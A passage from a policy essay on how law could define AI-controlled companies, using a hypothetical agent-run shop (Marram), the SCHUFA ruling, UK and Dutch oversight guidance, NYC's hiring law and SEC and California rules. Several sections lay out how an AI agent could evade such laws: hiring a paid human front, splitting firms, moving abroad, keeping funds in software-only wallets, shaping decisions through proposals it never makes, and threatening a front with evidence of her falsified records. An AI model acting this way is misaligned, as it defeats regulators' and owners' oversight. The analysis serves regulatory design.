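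The judges worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, the agency could claim that it had decided nothing, and the applicant could lose the protection of Article 22, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's statement that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Whether SCHUFA had made a decision therefore depended on how banks usually acted on its scores. The court did not say what percentage would count as drawing "strongly" on the score.

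The ruling concerns what happens after a low score, which can be very different from how often the bank's decisions match the scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 98 of those 100, and also refuses 200 of the other 900 because their jobs are insecure. It follows the score in only 798 cases, about 80 per cent, but a low score still decides the outcome for almost everyone who has one.

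Marram's agent could have the same kind of power. The shareholder might refuse a fifth of its proposals because she wants to save cash, but never buy anything it advises against. Her refusals would be real and would give her control over how much the company spends, but the agent would control what the company can buy. An inspector who looked only at her refusals would miss this, because the agent would exercise that control through the proposals it never makes.

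In versions B and C, the agent's proposal would count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, since the shareholder approves practically everything. The ruling is less useful for deciding who is responsible, because SCHUFA is a company that a regulator can order to explain its scores. If nobody directs Marram's agent, the regulator has no equivalent company to order.

### "No meaningful human involvement"

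Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

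The Act also defines "solely" to cover any decision made with "no meaningful human involvement". The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same words.

The ICO published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
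- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every case, because occasional spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the decision. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did.

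One of the ICO's examples resembles the dismissal at Andon Market. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as a human decision. The dismissal would probably count as one too, since people at Andon Labs raised the question and reviewed Luna's recommendation.

The guidance also distinguishes a system that makes a judgement from one that applies a rule a human has set. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, even though the till rejects the others. Knobel's gold-trading program would also count as applying a human's rule, because its founder chose the prices.

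The guidance gives odd results for version A of Marram. None of the orders would have meaningful human involvement, because the shareholder sets the strategy but does not look at individual orders. She would be more involved in version B, where she at least sees each proposal. Judging each decision separately makes sense for loan applicants, who want somebody to look at their own case, but a law on AI-held wealth is about who runs the company.

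The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final; its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming in November 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, so a legislature that borrowed the definition would be adopting one whose meaning is disputed.

### "Limited or no human intervention"

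Financial regulation uses a broader phrase. The EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines, "with limited or no human intervention", details of an order such as whether and when to place it, its price or its quantity. The definition excludes systems that only send orders to a trading venue or process them without choosing any of these details. Under a later EU regulation, trading can count as algorithmic even if decisions are automated at only one stage of an order.

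Because the definition includes "limited" intervention, a firm cannot avoid it by having a trader watch the screen and occasionally step in. This breadth is tolerable because the firm can go on trading, though it has to notify its regulator, test its systems and put limits on them. New York City's hiring law and California's privacy rules also cover some software when a human is nominally involved.

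If the definition covered ordinary purchases, it would include version A, where the agent places orders alone. Version B is harder to classify because the shareholder must approve each order, but the agent has already chosen the price and quantity. The answer would depend largely on whether a four-second approval is more than "limited intervention." That phrase, like the American rule on foreign investment, would work better in a register than in a ban.

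### Authority, information, competence, time and use

The Dutch data protection authority has explained in more detail than the ICO what makes a review meaningful. Its final guidance, from July 2025, includes questions for organisations about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that an earlier draft warned that time pressure and unclear screens can change the outcome.

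Five elements cover most of the British and Dutch criteria. The table shows how an inspector could look for each at Marram.

| Element | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The bank's settings show that a refusal stops the payment. Her income does not depend on approving. | The agent can submit the same order again under another description. |
| Information | Saved copies of what she saw before she approved, including facts from outside the agent. | A forty-page report can bury the one fact she needed. |
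| Competence | She sorts a set of old proposals into good and bad without the agent's help. | She may know the candle trade but not the mistakes that the agent tends to make. |
| Time | The log shows how long she had each proposal and how many arrived that day. | She can leave a proposal open on her screen while she has lunch. |
| Actual use | She has changed orders, telephoned suppliers or caught planted mistakes. | She can stage refusals, and a good agent gives her few reasons to refuse. |

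One missing element can make the others useless. For example, an expert with full authority and an excellent report can't review a contract in four seconds.

Time is the element Marram could fix most easily. The shareholder cannot study 10,000 proposals a month, but if ten contracts account for £1.6 million of the £2 million that Marram commits, she could cover 80 per cent of the money by spending two hours on each, or 20 hours in total. This would not satisfy the ICO's guidance for decisions about people, because each of the other 9,990 decisions would matter to somebody, but it would be a sensible approach under a law about wealth.

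An inspector can use documents and an interview to check whether the owner has the authority, information, competence and time to review the AI's recommendation. It is harder to establish whether the owner does review it, and recent experiments suggest that many people who have everything they need for a review don't do one.

### What people do with an AI's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

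Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which most participants could consult a chatbot on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment compared people with and without the chatbot, the second gave some people only 30 seconds per question, and the third paid some people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the questions in the first two experiments. The table shows what they did after consulting it.

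| Condition | People | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with chatbot | 238 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 257 | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 228 | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 212 | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 238 | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. People with it scored 71.0 per cent on the questions where it was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. They were more confident in their answers than people without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

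The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. People without it answered wrongly more than half the time, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one the question was designed to tempt them into. A better measure is the drop in correct answers on questions where the chatbot was wrong, from 45.8 per cent without access to it to 31.5 per cent with access.

The third experiment is the most relevant to Marram. Payment and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The shareholder in version B has a similar payment, because she keeps the profits, but she gets feedback slowly and may not learn until autumn that the umbrellas were a mistake. The woman in version C has neither, since her fee is the same whether or not the umbrellas sell.

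Solving puzzles with strangers on a screen differs greatly from running a company. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. In later interviews, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination and not acted on it. Most of Anthropic's testers let an obviously dangerous command through, which is harder to excuse.

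In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the supervision the policies expect. In his view, requiring a human can make things worse, because it reassures the public about a bad system and leaves a junior official to take the blame. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. He was writing mainly about risk scores for officials, but it would also be reasonable to ask a company that relies on its owner's approval to show that she catches mistakes.

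### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of AI, unlike experiments in which researchers rig the AI to fail. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

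Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. When users handed over personal decisions, they often asked for exact instructions, accepted them with a word such as "perfect", and seldom objected. Some sent messages that the AI had written and regretted it, but only 0.018 per cent of conversations showed signs of people acting against their values. That is probably an underestimate, since few people return to a chatbot to complain about earlier advice.

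People may still defer often despite these low percentages. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment, and count deference as a problem only if it distorts what people believe, value or do. Someone who lets an AI handle a technical task can score zero on all three. On this view, the shareholder in version B may not be disempowered by approving everything, because she wants Marram to make money and the agent is good at it.

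However, asking Marram's shareholder whether she was happy with her agent would tell an inspector little about whether it was serving her. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that the researchers had flagged as risky.

### When it makes sense to follow the agent

Shaw and Nave accept that following an AI can be the best choice when it is more accurate than the person. Based on their figures, if people behaved as they did in the first experiment, access to a chatbot would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. People working alone averaged 46 per cent. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they would average about 51 per cent, and with one that was right nine times out of ten, about 67 per cent.

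Marram's agent is right far more often than that. If 9,900 of its 10,000 monthly proposals are good, a shareholder who overruled it on instinct would mostly reject good ones. She could rationally decide to approve everything and spend her time on something else.

This is awkward for any law that depends on whether a human really reviewed the decision. The woman in version B had good reasons for reviewing nothing, while the woman in version C didn't review anything because nobody was paying her to. Both have the same log of four-second approvals, so a strict test of actual review would classify both companies as AI-controlled.

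One solution is to look for the review at an earlier stage. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes something similar for government officials who rely on AI. In the *Tameside* case, a British minister ordered a council to go ahead with a reorganisation of its schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. He had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, who were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed for the decision. Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

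Once a quarter, the shareholder in version B could run the agent on last year's sales, compare its forecasts with what customers bought, and have someone other than the agent check the twenty largest orders. Her later approvals would then rest on her own decision about the agent. This would also help with a question *Buzzle* left open, whether one general decision to trust an adviser covers all the adviser's later proposals.

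*Tameside* is a weak legal standard, though. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because more checking would have been sensible. Some lawyers want a stricter standard for AI. Huq thinks the existing one is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system makes its reliability central to a rational decision. A statute on AI-held wealth could avoid this dispute by specifying the required checks.

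### The power to refuse

Many owners would object that they can control something without reviewing it. A shopkeeper who has never questioned her bookkeeper still controls her books, because she could question him tomorrow. Under IFRS 10, unused rights can likewise give their holder control, and in *Wood v Holden* one judge gave weight to the bank's power to refuse.

The argument separates version B from version C well. In version B the shareholder can refuse a contract and lose only the contract. In version C the woman would lose her fee if she refused, and the agent could look for somebody else to sign. The argument also handles a case that a review test gets wrong. Suppose the woman in version C spends an hour reading every contract before she signs it. She would pass many tests of actual review, even though she signs the bad contracts along with the good ones.

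The argument is weaker when the owner cannot tell that she ought to refuse. Suppose the agent in version B starts buying a tenth of Marram's stock from a supplier that charges 5 per cent too much. On purchases of £2 million a month, that wastes £10,000. No single proposal looks wrong, so she approves them all. If she studies the accounts every quarter, she may notice after losing £30,000, and then she can change the agent's instructions or replace it. So her power to refuse gives her control over problems large enough to show up in the figures she looks at, but the agent controls anything smaller.

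It also matters whether the mistake will happen again. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected about one in five of the wrong answers they were given. If Marram's shareholder caught one bad proposal in five, she would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of the next ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and one might be enough to alert her to the rest. That figure is optimistic, because somebody who misses a mistake once will probably miss it again. If the agent instead made a single proposal to send the company's whole balance to an address from which nobody could recover it, she would have a 20 per cent chance of stopping it.

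A legislature could therefore require evidence of review only for large or irreversible purchases. For routine purchases that the company can reverse or survive, the power to refuse could be enough, even if no one has used it. The draft Dutch guidance similarly requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. It sets no quota of refusals, so an owner whose agent makes no serious mistakes would not have to refuse purchases just to meet the standard.

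Under such a rule, the shareholder in version B could keep approving refunds without reading them. She would fail on the £160,000 candle contract, which she approved in four seconds, but she could pass on the next one by reading it. Reading more carefully would not be enough for the woman in version C to pass. An inspector would need to know whether she has ever refused to sign and, if so, what happened to her fee the last time she did.

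## Whether any definition can be evaded by adding a human

A woman who signs for a fee, and who knows that an inspector will ask about refusals, can refuse something every month. An argument with three premises suggests that the same trick would defeat any definition of AI control:

1. Officials cannot see control itself, so a law has to rely on an observable marker, such as who signs, who can pay or who appoints the board.
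2. A cooperative human can supply almost any marker cheaply.
3. Whoever gains from leaving the AI in charge will pay her to do so.

If all three are true, the definition catches only people who neglected to hire a human. In ACAMS Today, Knobel describes a simple case where an AI agent remotely hires a nominee to open a company in person. That would leave a human involved, "even if only nominally".

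A company could appoint a token approver who signs everything, like the woman in version C of Marram. A contract could also describe the agent's instructions as advice, so that on paper she is a client taking a consultant's advice. The agent could also split its decisions among firms. If a statute covered companies whose agent commits more than £1 million a month, an agent that commits £1.8 million could work for two companies at £900,000 each. The company could also move abroad, and Knobel thinks secrecy jurisdictions that need cash might even let AI agents form companies directly, without anyone having to hire a human.

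### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing to a test of this argument. Employers that use certain hiring software must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached by other means.

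An employer could escape this definition by changing how it weights its criteria. Suppose it ranks applicants by a software score, an interview and references, weighted at 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The law covers the software at these weights, but apparently not if the employer changes them to 33, 34 and 33. Suppose also that the interviewers give almost everyone between 70 and 75 points, the referees give between 90 and 95, and the software gives between 20 and 90. Under the new weights, the interview and the references can each change an applicant's total by at most about 1.7 points, while the software can change it by 23. The software therefore still determines most of the ranking, although humans supply two thirds of the weight.

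Putting a human at the end of the process would not be enough to avoid the law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, applies the law to screening at any stage. Using the software before anyone applies would work better, because the law does not cover software that searches a collection of CVs and picks people to invite to apply. Software could then choose whom to invite, and humans could make every decision about those who applied.

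Some of this narrowness dates from before the law took effect. Matthew Scherer, a workers' rights lawyer, complained in Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023) that revisions had limited the law to tools that "almost completely replace" human decision-making. That overstates the limit, since the rules also cover a tool whose output counts for more than any other factor in the decision. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition. People who would pay a human to act as a front might first lobby for a definition that suits them.

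For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted reports and 12 notices. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that arrive after an application.

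By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. The law may not cover some of that software, so these figures don't show what share of companies evade it.

### Evasion, ignorance and weak enforcement

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which means that a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the employers' discretion as "unfettered", which is close to the truth in practice, although the city can fine an employer that decides wrongly. The seven explanations that Wright and colleagues give for an employer's silence have very different implications for the evasion argument:

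| Why an employer might appear silent | What it would amount to |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | Nothing to evade |
| It has not heard of the law | Ignorance |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Evasion, or an honest reading |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Delay |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | A breach that relies on weak enforcement |
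| It sends notices by email or post | Compliance with the notice rule |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Poor compliance |

Only an employer that has decided the definition does not cover it could be evading the law by adding a human. In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them. Both a firm with no software and a firm that kept a human in the process for show would give that answer. The closest examples to a token human approver are the employers that told applicants they did not rely *solely* on such tools. That is a poor defence, because the law also covers tools that substantially assist a human. Another employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, so the law changed its hiring process as well as its wording.

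There is better evidence of employers hiding results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the reports that employers did publish, only nine of 386 measurements fell below the level that often prompts a discrimination inquiry, although auditors said many tools on the market do worse. Fines under Local Law 144 could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Employers that withheld their audits would be breaking a duty they knew they had, and changing the definition would not stop them.

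Weak enforcement could explain much of the silence. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits. The department's review therefore missed every employer that had decided the law did not apply.

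The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why so few people complain. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department made little use of the city's technical experts when deciding which tools the law covered.

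The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. His strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

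Connecticut's wording is broader. From October 2027 its law will cover software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so an employer could not avoid the law by weighting the interview one percentage point more than the software's output. The broader coverage comes with lighter duties, since employers must give notice but do not have to commission audits.

Local Law 144 shows that a definition works badly when companies apply it to themselves and officials wait for complaints, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when officials investigate. The evidence also comes from employers that mostly already had humans in the process, since in 2024 no vendor appeared to sell a tool that fully replaced them. An AI that holds wealth, by contrast, might have to add a human by finding a stranger and trusting her with the money.

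### Shams and false records

Officials need something they can observe, but they need not announce in advance which observation will decide a case. The FCC, for example, gives no fixed weights to its questions about radio licences. A front can prepare much more easily for a test that counts signatures than for an inspector who might look at her emails, her telephone records or the timing of a payment.

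Courts can also disregard documents that misdescribe an arrangement. In *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967), an English case, Lord Justice Diplock described a sham as acts or documents meant to give a false appearance of the legal rights between the parties. All the parties must share that intention. Suppose the man in version C signs a contract to provide the woman with "advice", and both know she has to follow it. A court could ignore the label and treat the advice as instructions.

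The doctrine is less useful against a token approver, because her documents are mostly genuine. She is Marram's shareholder, and her signature binds the company to buy the candles. If no one is behind the agent, she also has no other legal person with whom to share an intention to mislead. The tax residence cases would be a better model for a statute, because judges in those cases could accept that a contract was genuine and still ask who had decided to sign it.

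Anyone who supplies false evidence also takes a legal risk. In England, dishonestly falsifying an accounting record carries up to seven years in prison. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that minutes recording "careful consideration" were false, because the phrase is vague. If the minutes instead recorded a call from the director to the supplier on 3 March, her phone company could show whether she made it. This is one reason to require specific records.

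Splitting the business or moving it abroad also leaves evidence. Two companies that share an agent, a supplier and a bank login look like one business, and a statute could add their spending together. Local Law 144 applies to jobs based at offices in New York City, so an employer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters to New Jersey. A law on AI-held wealth could similarly apply to companies that sell goods or keep bank accounts in the country. It would cover Marram's shop and its stock, but probably not an agent that trades only cryptocurrency.

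### The price of a human

The woman could approve 10,000 proposals a month in about eleven hours, at four seconds each. In a 160-hour month she could do the same for 14 companies, but then her name would appear 14 times on the company register, where an official could find it with one search. Avoiding this would require a different front for each company, and each additional front is another person who might reveal the arrangement.

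To review every proposal properly, at ten minutes each, Marram would need more than ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the ten largest contracts, at two hours each, would take 20 hours, which many companies could pay for. If the reviewer understands those contracts, can refuse them and does refuse the bad ones, Marram has obeyed the law. But she could also read everything carefully and then sign whatever the agent proposes, so a rule that measured only reading time would still be easy to satisfy.

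Whether anyone will pay for a front depends on how much it saves them. Suppose a special tax takes 10 per cent of an AI-controlled company's profits. Marram makes £500,000 a year, so the tax would be £50,000, while a front costs £20,000. If officials catch the company, it owes the tax and a £200,000 penalty. Evasion then costs £32,500 on average if the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and £70,000 if it is 20 per cent. It saves money on average only if the chance is below 12 per cent.

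A ban changes this calculation, because evading it would protect the company's whole £500,000 profit. A £200,000 penalty would not deter the company even if detection were certain, unless officials could also seize the profit. The evasion argument is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a modest tax, and weakest against a register that requires only a form.

The calculation holds only if somebody minds losing money. An agent that pursues profit might treat fines as a cost, but Knobel is right that it has no reason to fear prison. The woman does have reason to fear it, and by adding her, the agent gives officials somebody to question, prosecute or offer a deal. Knobel wants an accountable human in every company. In ACAMS Today, he suggests that this person might also have to live in the country, and that a licensed professional might have to confirm that the person exists. The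 professional would risk losing their licence. Both requirements would make fronts more expensive, but neither would show that the woman makes any decisions.

### A front who keeps the money

Suppose the woman in version C is acting only for the agent. She owns all the shares and is the only director, so she could take her passport and the company's papers to the bank, cancel the agent's access and, after leaving enough for the creditors, pay herself the rest of the money. Nobody could make her keep passing on the profits. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot sue her, and no court would treat her promise to it as a contract.

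Her temptation grows as the agent makes more money. Marram's bank account holds £200,000, which is ten years of her fees. If the agent left £500,000 of profit in the company every year, the account would gain £2 million in four years, equal to a hundred years of her fees. The agent could raise her pay, keep the balance low or find somebody more honest, but each would make the arrangement more expensive or less useful for holding wealth.

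A human who hires a front is better protected than an agent that does. The man who installed the agent could have the woman sign a declaration that she holds the shares on trust for him. If she kept the money, he could sue, though he would have to reveal the arrangement and a judge might hold its purpose against him. An agent could try to do the same by having a second company, with its own front, hold the claim against her. The agent would then depend on two people, who could agree to split the money.

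A legislature could exploit this insecurity by offering immunity to fronts. Competition authorities already do something similar for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. At present the woman would lose her fee by reporting the arrangement and might incriminate herself. With immunity and a reward of 10 per cent of the company's value, she would receive £200,000 for reporting a £2 million company. The reward should not be much larger, or people might set up AI-run companies just to report them.

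### Keys, information and loyalty

The agent could protect itself by keeping the money outside Marram, for example in a wallet that only software can use. Her shares would then be worth only what was left in the company. But this would weaken the appearance of ownership that the agent hired her to provide. An inspector who found that Marram's profits went to a wallet its only shareholder could not open would no longer find her signature on the contracts very convincing.

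What the agent knows also gives it power over her. If only the agent knows which suppliers offer credit and where the stock is, Marram could fail within weeks of her seizing it. This protects a working business better than it protects cash, since she could take the £200,000 and let the rest collapse. The agent may also have proof that she falsified records, and could threaten to send it to the police. An offer of immunity would remove most of that threat if she knew about it and believed it.

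Loyalty is the hardest to counter. Andy Ayrey tried to carry out Truth Terminal's stated wishes, although the bot had no evident means of forcing him. A willing follower needs no enforcement, so there may be no secret contract for a court to set aside and no fee on their bank statement. There may also be no reward large enough to make them report the agent.

Such a person is harder to find than someone who will sign for £20,000 a year, which counts against the premise that any cooperative human will do. But an agent that talks to thousands of people needs to find only one. It might also be unclear whether she is a front, because she could stop whenever she liked. The British register already covers a human equivalent, the founder whose advice the majority shareholder almost always follows, without requiring proof of pressure or payment. If a legislature extended that example to software,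 the definition would still cover Marram despite her loyalty, though officials would have to learn of that loyalty from her messages or from what she told them.

Even if she stays loyal, other people could end up with the agent's money. If she went bankrupt, her creditors could take the shares, and in a divorce a court could award some of them to her husband. When she died, the shares would pass to heirs who might never have heard of the agent.

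## Whether a definition would cover ordinary business

A law that tests more than signatures can make fronts harder to use, but one objection is that many honest owners would fail the test too. At Marram, a test strict enough to catch the woman who signs for a fee in version C may also catch the owner in version B, who trusts a reliable agent. As agents improve, fewer owners have good reason to read every proposal, so a fixed standard of review would flag more companies each year even if nobody hired another front.

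### A quarter of American workplaces

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 per cent of American business establishments now use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey. That is 2.3 points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Growth in AI use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, but more than half of those with over 250 expect to use AI within six months.

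The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Counting firms understates how much of the economy a law on AI use would affect, because larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms that used AI in some business function last winter accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

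Most of these firms are far from handing control to an AI. A bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot, for example, counts as an AI user. A careless definition could cover as many companies as these figures count, far more than a good definition would.

The harder cases are firms where AI does most of one kind of work. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic's staff and software contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. A test based on the agent's share of the work would classify Anthropic's programming as AI-controlled, but programming is only part of what the company does. A three-person firm that sells a single app does little besides programming. If its agent writes 90 per cent of the code, answers customers and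 sends the invoices, the test could classify the whole firm as AI-controlled, even if the owners choose every feature and set every price.

A broad definition of control would cover even more ordinary business if the law also defined AI broadly. Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions he surveyed define AI so loosely that the term would include a dollar-store calculator. A demanding test of control would exclude a calculator because it cannot run a company, but a weak test might include slightly more capable software. For example, a law covering any program that moves money with "limited or no human intervention", a phrase from European trading rules, could apply to the standing order that pays Marram's rent.

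### Spreadsheets as "covered technology"

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers because it worried that their software might steer clients towards whatever earned the firm the most money. The proposal defined "covered technology" as any method, from a formula to a language model, that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm that used covered technology in its dealings with investors would have to look for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of its clients', the firm would have to remove it or neutralise its effect, rather than just tell clients about it.

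The SEC chose broad wording so that the rule would still apply as technology changed. The SEC said the definition would cover a spreadsheet that uses past correlations between business cycles and market returns to recommend how clients should divide their investments. It would not cover a chatbot that resets passwords, or software that only informs investors, such as a web page showing an account balance.

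Hester Peirce, one of the SEC's five commissioners, voted against the proposal and warned in *Through the Looking Glass* (Peirce, 2023) that the definition could also cover common software and mathematical formulas. SBAI, which represents hedge funds and other alternative investment managers, complained that it covered "virtually any tool, whether analogue or digital". These critics had an interest in lighter regulation, but the SEC's spreadsheet example supports them. CCH (2024) reports that most members of the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee also wanted some of the definitions narrowed.

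The SEC had tried to make its broad definition less burdensome by asking less of firms with simple tools. Peirce cites estimates that such a firm would spend 25 hours on compliance initially and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, compared with 350 and 175 hours for a firm with complex tools. She found these numbers hard to reconcile with the procedures in the proposal, and expected small firms to give up useful software.

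The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It gave no reason specific to this proposal in the withdrawal notice, SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), which also covers about a dozen others. The SEC also had a new chair by then, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the definition was the reason the rule failed.

The definition depended on what a tool does, regardless of who makes the final decision. If adapted for trading companies, it would cover a spreadsheet that a shopkeeper uses to work out when to reorder candles. A definition of AI control has a better starting point because it concerns who decides. But it would also cover ordinary business if it treated an AI as a controller whenever the AI "guides" the owner.

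### California's retreat

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition in its rules on automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The draft rules at first covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency removed that category in May 2025, along with software that merely executes a decision, according to Alston Privacy. The agency's final rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making.

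The official cost estimates fell sharply. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* gives the agency's figures for the automated-decision rules alone. The full package also included rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. California Department of Finance (2024) gives the package's original first-year estimate, WSGR Data Advisor's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) gives the revised one, and IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* compares the ten-year totals.

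| Estimated cost to businesses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-decision rules, first year | $834 million | $143 million |
| Whole package, first year | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Whole package, ten years | $10 billion | $4.8 billion |

The agency's staff also predicted that 90 per cent of the businesses that would have had to comply with the automated-decision rules no longer would. Since the predicted total cost fell by only 83 per cent, the average cost per business still covered rose by about 70 per cent. The agency therefore seems to have excluded mostly businesses that would have had relatively little to do to comply.

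Some of these savings came from changes other than the new wording. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the agency also shortened its list of significant decisions, narrowed the cybersecurity audits and phased them in. The starting figures are also disputed. CalChamber (2024), a business group, published a review arguing that the original $3.5 billion was much too low. The final package still affects 52,326 businesses, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*.

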